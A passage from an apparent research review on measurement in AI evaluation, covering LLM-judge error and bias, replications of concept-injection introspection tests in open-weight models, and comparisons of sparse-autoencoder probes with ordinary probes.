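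In this case, comparing the judge's *J* between the two models would have signaled a possible problem. *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. On mathematics questions the interval included zero (−0.25 to +0.02), but using shared error rates still produced a significant 8.9-point deficit for Gemma when the true difference between the models was 0.3 points.

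### A trend created by the word "you"

Errors can also vary within a single dataset. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, asked whether comments on news sites become more toxic deeper in a reply thread. They used 1.25 million comments that crowd workers had already rated, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. By these labels, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each reply level. When Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the same comments, the share rose by 0.93 points per level.

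Haiku tended to label comments toxic when they addressed someone as "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" (or a related word such as "your") and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10% of these groups. Deeper replies address other people more often, so Haiku wrongly flagged more of them. When Yue and Vance replaced these words with third-person ones in a 5% sample, the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's shrank by two-thirds.

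They then drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, as a typical study might, and recorded whether each showed a significant rise, a significant fall or neither. The result from Haiku's labels differed from the result from the crowd's labels in 70% to 100% of the samples, depending on sample size. The two results were opposite in 7% of the smallest samples and 48% of the largest. The crowd's labels showed a significant trend in 48% of the largest samples, so Haiku's labels reversed essentially all of those findings. In most of the other disagreements, Haiku's labels showed a significant rise and the crowd's showed no significant trend.

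The standard correction more than doubled Haiku's false trend, to 2.02 points per level. It used the same sensitivity and specificity for all comments, although Haiku's specificity fell with depth. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also increased the false trend.

The crowd workers had rated each reply without seeing the comment it answered, so Haiku could have detected real toxicity that they missed. But other people had rated about 9,900 of the replies with that comment in view, and toxicity also fell slightly with depth in their labels.

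High agreement with human labels would not rule out such a problem. Yue and Vance calculate that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd does could still produce a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. They recommend selecting comments for people to label according to how much each could affect the trend, then using those labels to correct the estimate. In their simulations, about a thousand human labels chosen this way were enough to rule out Haiku's rise.

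Simulating random mistakes does not rule out systematic bias, as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) notes. It flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations and found that the ranking of models stayed stable. A more direct test is to compare the conclusions drawn from the AI labels with those drawn from reference labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) does this for social science questions, checking whether AI labels change the direction or statistical significance of a result.

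### Changing the judge

Two judges with the same accuracy can give quite different scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) built 60 judges by combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge marked the same 600 answers to difficult exam questions, with the correct answers for reference. The judges' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% and averaged 96.5%.

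The judges differed much more in leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. Leniency averaged 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed one. The choice of model affected it even more, while reasoning effort made little difference. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600 answers. The score is 3.5 points too high if all 21 are wrong answers it passed, and 3.5 points too low if all are right answers it rejected. Two equally accurate judges could therefore give scores 7 points apart.

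The accuracy figures may be too high. For 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct because at least 90% of the judges agreed on it, so a mistake that nearly all the judges made would count as a correct verdict. On the other 47 answers, which the researchers resolved by hand, judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

Prompt wording can matter more when the judgement is less clear-cut. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one Claude model with 12 differently worded prompts for judging whether responses were harmful. The measured rate of harmful responses changed by up to 24.2 points, but the experiment does not show which prompt was most accurate.

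Replacing a judge with a newer or larger model also changes the measurement, and does not reliably improve it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series on four sets of human judgements. After Holm's correction for 18 tests, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size was a significant improvement, and only on two of the four sets. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the sets that compare two answers. The stronger judges were less sensitive to the order of the two answers, but swapping the answers still changed 14.7% of the newest MiniMax model's verdicts.

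### Juries

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. A common formula estimates how many independent votes a jury is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

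If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

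Sampling the same model repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models on one test set, so five votes were equivalent to barely more than one independent vote. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The MiniMax models' correlations were around 0.7, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors had been independent.

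Averaging numerical ratings can work better. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three different models' ratings for sentiment and toxicity, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 35% to 37%. This is close to the reduction of about 42% expected from averaging three unrelated errors of similar size. Some of their models tended to rate too high and others too low, and averaging cancels out these biases. It would not remove a mistake that all the models share.

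### Errors in human labels

These methods treat human labels as the standard, but people also make mistakes and disagree. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight attempts to reproduce six experiments in which people had judged computer-generated text. Some attempts matched the original results almost perfectly. Two laboratories repeated a comparison of four paraphrasing systems, and both got the original ranking.

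Other results changed completely. In one experiment, two people checked definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. The table gives the percentage of definitions in which both found an error, and the results when Belz and colleagues gave language models the same task.

| System that wrote the definitions | Original study | Reproduction | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16 | 57 | 25 |
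| GeDi | 33 | 51 | 35 |
| DExperts | 67 | 54 | 85 |

In an experiment on rewriting text in another style, the system that originally scored highest for preserving meaning scored lowest in the reproduction. Two laboratories that repeated a comparison of two summarising programs disagreed about which was better. In another case, ratings on a five-point scale were 0.6 to 0.9 points lower in the reproduction, but the order of the systems stayed the same.

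In the ReproNLP studies since 2023, results tended to reproduce better when more people evaluated the outputs and when they compared outputs directly instead of rating each one separately. Among the 14 evaluations with at least seven evaluators, only one reproduced very poorly. The studies differed in many other ways, so these results don't establish that either factor improved reproducibility.

Belz and colleagues suggest that when language models agree with only one of two human studies, that study is more likely to be right. For the scientific definitions, this favours the original result. But language models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Belz and colleagues also caution that the second group of evaluators may have been unusual.

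Human labels therefore remain useful as a reference, but researchers also need to measure how reliable they are, because the correction formula assumes that they are right and any human mistakes carry over into the corrected score. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a survey of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of studies with an AI judge explicitly checked it against human judgments.

### What a re-labelling should report

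Crayton, Fiedler, and Yang and colleagues each propose reporting standards. Together, their recommendations would have researchers publish the following:

- **The judge and its instructions.** This includes the model version, the full prompt and the definition of each label, as well as how the software handles replies it cannot read. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the program silently recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A, so they could not tell how much of an apparent improvement was real.
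- **How the researchers chose the sample.** Crayton's scorer had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916 on the balanced sample but 0.669 on a sample rich in difficult cases. Difficult cases are good for finding faults, but they do not show how often those faults occur in the full study.
- **Errors in each condition.** Readers need the numbers of correct labels, false alarms and missed cases for each prompt or model, with sensitivity, specificity and their intervals. If two models share a calibration set, the report should justify this and give the difference in *J*.
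- **The comparison under each set of labels.** Both judges should label the same items, and the report should give an interval for the change in the result. It is best to decide in advance how large a change would matter.
- **Agreement between judges, including people.** For a jury, this means the correlation between errors as well as the number of votes. For human labels, it means how many people labelled each item, how often they agreed and how the researchers settled disagreements.
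- **The outputs and individual labels.** Crayton released the replies and both sets of new labels, so others can add human labels to the same 1,200 replies without running the six models again.

Checking a comparison this way can take more labels than an ordinary accuracy check. Crayton's comparison of the four arms required 2,400 labels from the two models. Crayton also estimates that each arm would need about 292 replies without unsupported claims to detect a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates between two arms. The balanced sample had between 20 and 38 such replies in each arm.

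## Detecting injected concepts: replications in open models

A model's descriptions of its own internal activity are hard to check because researchers usually don't know the right answer. To get around this, concept injection changes the activity in a known way, and the researcher then asks the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026) tried this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and other groups have since tried it on open-weight models.

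### How the test works

A model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token at every layer. Adding a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to the activations can push the model towards a particular concept. Lindsey's procedure had four steps:

1. **Derive a vector for the concept.** Lindsey asked the model to talk about a word such as "bread", recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other words.
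2. **Add it while the model runs.** At the same layer, the activations *h* become *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the vector and *α* is the strength. The injection started just before the question and continued through the reply.
3. **Ask the model.** The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.
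4. **Judge the reply.** Claude Sonnet 4 counted a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept. The claim had to come no later than the word itself, because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model, with an injection strength of 2. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength. For 10 successes in 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 33%, and choosing the best combination after seeing the results tends to inflate the estimate. The model often failed to report weaker injections, and stronger ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect one.

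Lindsey also tried a prompt that told the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming a detection. The success rate was similar, at 18% of 50 trials. When asked the plainer question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one, but only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested any awareness of the concept. The absence of false alarms therefore depended on the prompt, and most of the additional yes-answers were not evidence of introspection as Lindsey defined it.

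### Three replications

Nobody outside Anthropic can inject vectors into Claude, so other groups can replicate the study on other models but cannot reproduce it. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) stayed closest to the original. Macar, Yang and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) used a similar test to study what happens inside the model. Lindsey is a co-author, so their study is not fully independent of the original. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) changed the design most. They injected the concept only during the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model had to rely on stored information about the earlier text.

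| | Lindsey | Lederman and Mahowald | Macar and colleagues | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.1 | Qwen3-235B; Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 3 27B; some tests on Qwen3-235B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
| Prompt | Explains injection, then asks about a "thought" | Same | Same question | Asks about an earlier injection, with or without a document on introspection |
| Layer and strength | About two-thirds through; 2 | Qwen: layers 20–90; 3.5–6. Llama: layers 20–90; 7–10 | Gemma: layer 37 of 62; 4 | Layers 21–42 of 64 together; 20 |
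| Injected trials | 50 per setting | 61,575; 26,272 | 500 concepts | 9 concepts, 10 versions of each vector |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30; 0 of 50 | 0% | 0.2% without the document; 0.8% with it |
| Other controls | Unrelated questions, random vectors | Unrelated, third-person and absurd questions | Other prompts and dialogue formats | Unrelated questions, random noise |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Haiku | A language model | None; probability of "yes" |
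| Result | Detects and names the concept: 20% | Detects: 4–54%; 4–32%. Names: 1–14%; 1–13% | Detects: 39% | "Yes": 0.3% without the document; 39.9% with it |

The ranges for Lederman and Mahowald show how the results varied by layer. Their prompt and injection timing match the original, and their 821 concepts include Lindsey's 50. But the 54% for Qwen counts every reply that claimed detection, so it is not comparable with Lindsey's 20%. The 14% and 13% of replies that also named the concept are more comparable.

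Even that comparison is loose. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of the calculation, whereas Lindsey counted them as failures, and Lederman and Mahowald also told their judge to be very lenient about what counted as the right concept. Both choices raise their rates, while averaging over several strengths probably lowers them. The strengths aren't comparable across studies either, because the length of the vector depends on the model and on how the researchers derived the vector.

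The fairest comparisons are within each study, between trials with and without an injection under the same prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' figures of 0.3% and 39.9% are also comparable, since only the document changed. The document explained how a model might access earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. But it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, where guessing would give 50%. With a vaguer question, the original Qwen model did best (84%) when meaningless filler text replaced the document.

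### What zero false alarms can show

If a model has a false-alarm rate of *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, no false alarms in 30 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. The limit is 6% for 50 trials and 3% for Lindsey's 100.

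Qwen3-235B's 54% detection rate at its best layer and Llama's 32% are far above the limit on the false-alarm rate, but the lowest detection rates are not. At layer 80, Qwen's detection rate was 3.6%. If its false-alarm rate were also 3.6%, about a third of experiments with 30 control trials would have no false alarms (0.964^30 = 0.33). Lederman and Mahowald report detection significantly above zero across layers, but the relevant comparison is with the false-alarm rate. They ran nearly 88,000 trials with an injection, so a few hundred more without one would have added little work. Finding no false alarms in 300 control trials would have lowered the limit to 1%.

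Macar and colleagues' results show why the false-alarm rate matters. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported detecting about 40% of injections, almost the same as the finished model's 39%. But the earlier version also reported detections in 42% of trials without an injection, so its answers didn't indicate whether a concept had been injected. In another model, OLMo, the false alarms disappeared only after the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

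### A bias towards "yes"

Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to say yes to any question, and trials without an injection cannot reveal this. To check, researchers inject a concept and ask questions whose correct answer is still no. Lindsey used 20 such questions, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald found little increase on the same questions in their two models.

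They then asked questions closer to the original prompt. They told Qwen that they could give it the feeling of having hands and would do so on half of the trials. With an injection at layer 30 and a strength of 6, Qwen said it could feel hands 29% of the time. When they asked in the same format whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes in 16% of coherent replies. Without an injection, it always said no to the cow question.

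In another control, the model was shown a conversation between a researcher and a second model and asked whether the second model had received an injection. It had no evidence either way. At many layers, an injection into the first model made it answer yes about as often as when asked about itself. At those layers, its reports about itself may reflect only a bias toward answering yes. Lederman and Mahowald ran some of their later experiments at layers 20 to 35, where Qwen answered yes more often about itself than about the other model. Macar and colleagues tested Qwen at layer 75, outside this range.

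In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated that difference as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the prompt about another model was also much longer. When they wrote equally long prompts about Qwen itself, Qwen said yes about as rarely as it had for the other model. It said yes much more often to a short question about another model, though in many cases still less often than to the question about itself. The difference therefore came at least partly from prompt length, and Lederman and Mahowald are now less confident in their original interpretation.

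Easy factual questions are a weak control for yes-bias. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by ten on every question. A 0.01% chance of "yes" would rise to only 0.1%, while a 5% chance would rise to 34%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw a similar pattern. The injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on easy questions, but by up to 26 points on questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest change on the introspection question was 39 points, but under several prompts the probability changed more on the confusing questions than on the introspection question.

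Lederman and Mahowald report some evidence against a general bias of this kind. They estimated the odds of "yes" from the activations at each layer, using only trials in which the model denied detecting anything. Injection often raised these odds at least tenfold in the middle layers, but it usually lowered them on the unrelated questions.

A better solution is to avoid yes-or-no answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or at none, and asked the model which word was affected. They read the answer from the probabilities of the allowed labels, so they didn't need a judge. A bias towards reporting an injection would not help the model choose the right word.

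| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The reported figures are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, and the results depended heavily on the labels. For example, with the digits in shuffled order, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary tests, so the accuracy would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

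### The concept or only a disturbance

A model might reliably detect that something is unusual without identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that their models detect only that something is unusual. When Qwen reported a detection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. If the models had partial information about the concept, their wrong answers should be related to it, but they were mostly common, concrete words.

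The correct answers are not strong evidence of such knowledge either, because an injected vector makes a model more likely to mention the concept even if it has detected nothing. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen claimed detection about as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less often at the later layers. Its wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into the reply, and the correct ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. These results are consistent with the model first reporting a disturbance and then drifting towards the concept as it writes.

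Macar and colleagues found a similar separation in Gemma between detecting an injected concept and identifying it. They found features that normally make the model more likely to answer "no" and that become less active after an injection. Restoring these features to their usual values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers began the reply with a claim of detection and let Gemma fill in the concept, the same change lowered the rate of correct answers only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

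Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They asked their model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine and measured how much information its choice carried. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. With the explanatory document, the model's internal state near the last layer gave 1.05 bits, enough to roughly halve the list of candidates. Under the best of the 24 prompts it gave 1.66 bits, although the model never identified "cats" or "bread". Prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, but not in the two larger models the team tested.

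Lederman and Mahowald reply that this design cannot distinguish recognising a concept from being more likely to choose it. Traces of an injected "death" vector could make the model more likely to pick "death" from a list even if it hasn't recognised the injection. The information is present in the model, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it to report on itself.

Detection also depends on which vector the researcher injects, even though the model often can't say which concept the vector represents. In Lindsey's study, random vectors produced detections in only 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were as large as a concept vector injected at strength 8. Random noise had almost no effect in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test, and in Zou and colleagues' test, models given random vectors did worse than chance at naming the position. Macar and colleagues could predict from a concept's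 vector alone whether Gemma would tend to detect it, with 76% accuracy where guessing would give 50%.

### Telling an injection from a change to the input

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested in *Can LLMs Introspect?* whether models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. Lindsey's design can't distinguish these possibilities, because the activations are unusual only when there is an injection. Singh and colleagues added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept and must bring it up constantly.

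Offered only "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of the trials that had one, in none of the ordinary controls, and in 48.5% of the trials with the altered prompt. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, prompt manipulation. With a conversational version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Model says nothing happened | Model says injection | Model says prompt manipulation |
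|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected the concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Altered the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

When there was an injection, the model was about as likely to choose the prompt as the injection. It still chose "injection" more than twice as often for real injections as for altered prompts, so its answers were somewhat informative. With a different wording, it performed near chance and favoured "injection". Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the two-option test is not evidence of introspection, because sensitivity to any irregularity would also produce it. They do not claim that models cannot introspect.

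The two changes share a concept but are otherwise not closely matched. The altered prompt is a long series of blunt instructions in plain view, yet Llama still said that nothing had happened in 55% of those trials. This suggests it had trouble with the whole task, not just with telling the two causes apart. A closer match would use text that changes the activations about as much as the injection does.

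In a related earlier test, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. The Claude models could often repeat the sentence exactly and, when asked separately, name a word related to the concept, so the injection had not simply replaced the text. But the prompts specified which piece of information to retrieve, so the test did not require the model to work out where the concept came from.

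Part of the dispute is about definitions. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and does not merely translate it into an answer. As a control, they replaced the marked words with the concept words instead of injecting the concepts, and the models rarely picked out the changed position. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent something about its own processing. A simple internal anomaly detector that triggers the words "my activations were altered" would not meet that standard, however accurate it was, and passing the three-option test would not be enough to meet it either.

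### What has replicated

Studies have replicated detection above the control rate in several open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including with Lindsey's original question and in tests that use no AI judge. The rates depend heavily on the protocol. Qwen2.5-72B detected none of the real injections in Singh and colleagues' two-option test, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured 89% accuracy for the same model with their explanatory document.

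Detection has not replicated well when the prompt does not explain the experiment. When Macar and colleagues asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, both of their models gave more false alarms and detected fewer injections than with the original prompt. No replication has shown that a model names an injected concept because it recognises that concept, and none has used a controlled series of models to test Lindsey's suggestion that the ability grows with general capability.

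Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found no detection in eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the models' internal activity while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then compared their reports with those from sham runs in which nothing was altered. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and an equivalence test ruled out all but a tiny effect. Such a tight result is easier to get when a model's answers hardly vary. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, which fixes its AUROC at exactly 0.5. Its stated confidence did differ between real and sham runs, with an AUROC of 0.647.

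Zou and colleagues also used small models, so size alone cannot explain why their positive results differ from Ferrara's. But they tuned the layer and strength and selected the concepts that worked best, while Ferrara used a broader set of internal changes. Ferrara also showed that the activations contained the relevant information, since a simple classifier trained on them could tell real interventions from sham ones with 75% and 96% accuracy in two of the models. After being trained to report such interventions, one model classified all 200 test runs correctly.

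## Sparse autoencoders against stronger baselines

Lindsey made each concept vector from a word chosen in advance. Many interpretability researchers would prefer to discover which concepts a model represents without choosing them first, and a common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The encoder turns the activations *h* for one token into a longer list *z* that is mostly zeros, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from it:

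*ĥ* = *b* + *Dz*

Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and *b* is a fixed offset. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* × (penalty for active features)

so the network has to rebuild the activations accurately from few features. For the small version of GPT-2, 768 activations might become 16,384 features, with about 32 active on a typical token. Researchers work out what a feature represents afterwards, by looking at the text that activates it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer language model, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet.

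Researchers can't directly check whether the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) match the concepts a model uses, because there is no agreed list of those concepts. They can check whether the features help with a practical task, such as probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as whether a text is toxic, from a model's activations. An SAE probe uses the SAE's features instead of the activations. If the features match the model's concepts, an SAE probe should need less data than an ordinary probe, because it only has to pick out a few relevant features.

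An early result supported this idea. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that SAE probes could slightly outperform ordinary probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B's activations on the last token of each text. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The inputs were the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

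The ordinary probes used five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on the principal components of the activations, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network. The researchers tried ten settings for each method and measured performance by AUROC.

| Setting | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Slightly worse with SAE probes available |
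| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Changed inputs | Translated or altered test texts, 8 datasets | SAE probes often worse |

In the first three settings, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether someone who already had the five ordinary methods would benefit from adding six SAE probes (three dictionary sizes, each with 16 or 128 features). For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured it on separate test data.

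Choosing the best method by its test score would favour the side with more methods. Suppose all eleven methods have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of five scores averages about 0.823, and the best of eleven about 0.832, so six useless additions would seem to help by nearly 0.01. If the method is chosen on validation data instead, its test score averages 0.80 in both cases. Real scores on the same test set tend to be correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

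This procedure can also disadvantage SAE probes, because every extra method is another chance to choose one that did well on the validation data by luck. With very few training examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of an SAE probe. But SAE probes also did worse on average in direct comparisons with logistic regression. The researchers used the layer where ordinary probes worked best, which could have favoured the baselines, but they also used test scores to choose the dictionaries and the number of features, which could have favoured the SAE probes.

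For the last two settings, the validation data did not resemble the test data, so the team compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe. Features may fail when the inputs change. For example, a feature for mentions of living rooms identified the English phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

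The team repeated the first four settings on Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries from a different group, and again found no overall advantage for SAE probes, though they did better on a few datasets.

### When both probes can read every token

Bricken and colleagues' SAE probes had used every token in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last. If a text mentions a weapon in its first sentence, the activations on its last token may contain little information about it. Pooling combines values across tokens. For example, max-pooling takes each feature's highest value in the text.

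Bricken and colleagues had also max-pooled the activations for their ordinary probe, which made it a weak baseline. A feature's highest value shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the text. But the model spreads each concept across many activations, so a single activation usually has no clear meaning, and taking the highest value of each one combines numbers from different tokens.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to use:

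score = Σ *aₜ* (*xₜ* · *v*), where the weights *aₜ* are the softmax of *xₜ* · *q*

Here *xₜ* is the list of activations on token *t*. The learned vector *q* determines how much weight each token gets, and *v* determines what the probe detects in that token's activations. The softmax makes the weights positive numbers that add up to 1.

| SAE probe | Ordinary probe | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
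|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled, chosen on validation data | Last token or learned weights, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

SAE probes looked much better when only they could pool across tokens, but more than half of that improvement disappeared once the ordinary probe could pool too. For example, in recognising headlines about Iran, the last-token probe scored 0.991, the best of six SAE variants 0.998 and the ordinary probe with learned pooling weights 0.996. In judging statements about everyday physics, they scored 0.885, 0.854 and 0.903 respectively.

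The exact percentages call for some caution because the paper reports 60 datasets in this test, and no whole number of wins out of 60 makes 2.2%. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% also represents only a few datasets, and it reflects both the stronger baseline and the switch to choosing on validation data. Still, the comparison has the same flaw as the mathematical reasoning studies that underestimated their starting models.

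### Why another study found an advantage

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that SAE probes did better than ordinary ones at detecting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. On the toxicity task, SAE probes had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for ordinary probes, and the gap persisted with less training data.

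| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a chat version of the 9B model |
| Tasks | 113 datasets on many subjects | Mainly safety tasks |
| Tokens for the SAE probe | Last token, or highest value over all tokens | Sum over all tokens |
| Features | The 16 or 128 that differed most between classes | The whole dictionary, with each feature recorded as on or off |
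| Classifier | Logistic regression that sets many weights to zero | Logistic regression that shrinks all weights |
| Ordinary probe | Five methods on the last token, plus one with learned token weights | Last token only |
| Score | AUROC | F1 |

In Gallifant and colleagues' main comparison, the SAE probe pooled features from all tokens, while the ordinary probe used activations from only one, so the comparison can't show whether the features or the pooling produced the gain. Separating the two effects requires at least four conditions, with SAE features and ordinary activations each tested with and without pooling. The study didn't include an ordinary probe with pooling.

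Kantamneni and colleagues found that recording features as on or off made their SAE probes worse. But they applied the cut-off to each feature's highest value across tokens and kept only 128 features, whereas Gallifant and colleagues applied it to each feature's sum across tokens and kept the whole dictionary. A feature that is weakly active on many tokens can pass the cut-off when its values are summed without passing it on any one token. Kantamneni and colleagues' test is therefore not a reproduction of Gallifant and colleagues' positive result.

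The positive result also depends partly on whether one compares peak or average scores. When Gallifant and colleagues trained probes in one language and tested them in another, the full set of SAE features had the highest peak scores, but a small selection of features had a higher average and its scores varied less.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, concludes that the two sets of findings need not contradict each other. The studies differ in how they pool tokens, select features, train the classifier and build the baseline. Both studies examined pooling, so the disagreement can't be explained by one pooling and the other not. The review compares published results, so it cannot show how much each difference matters.

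Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest that a matched study should hold these things fixed:

- the model and layer
- the division of each dataset into training, validation and test examples
- the number of labels available to each method
- the effort spent on tuning each method

Researchers could then vary the pooling, the feature selection, the classifier's flexibility and whether the dictionary is trained for the task. For a fair comparison, the ordinary probe must have the same options wherever they make sense.

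### A matched pair of autoencoders

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) starts from the fact that two autoencoders can have the same reconstruction error but lose different information. If one makes errors in a direction that a toxicity probe uses, and the other makes equally large errors in directions the probe doesn't use, only the first will worsen the probe's performance.

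Deshpande's new training method penalises such losses. It uses ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. For *n* tokens with activations *X*, the probe's predictions of any target *y* are *K*(*X*)*y*, where

*K*(*X*) = *X*(*X*ᵀ*X* + *nλI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ

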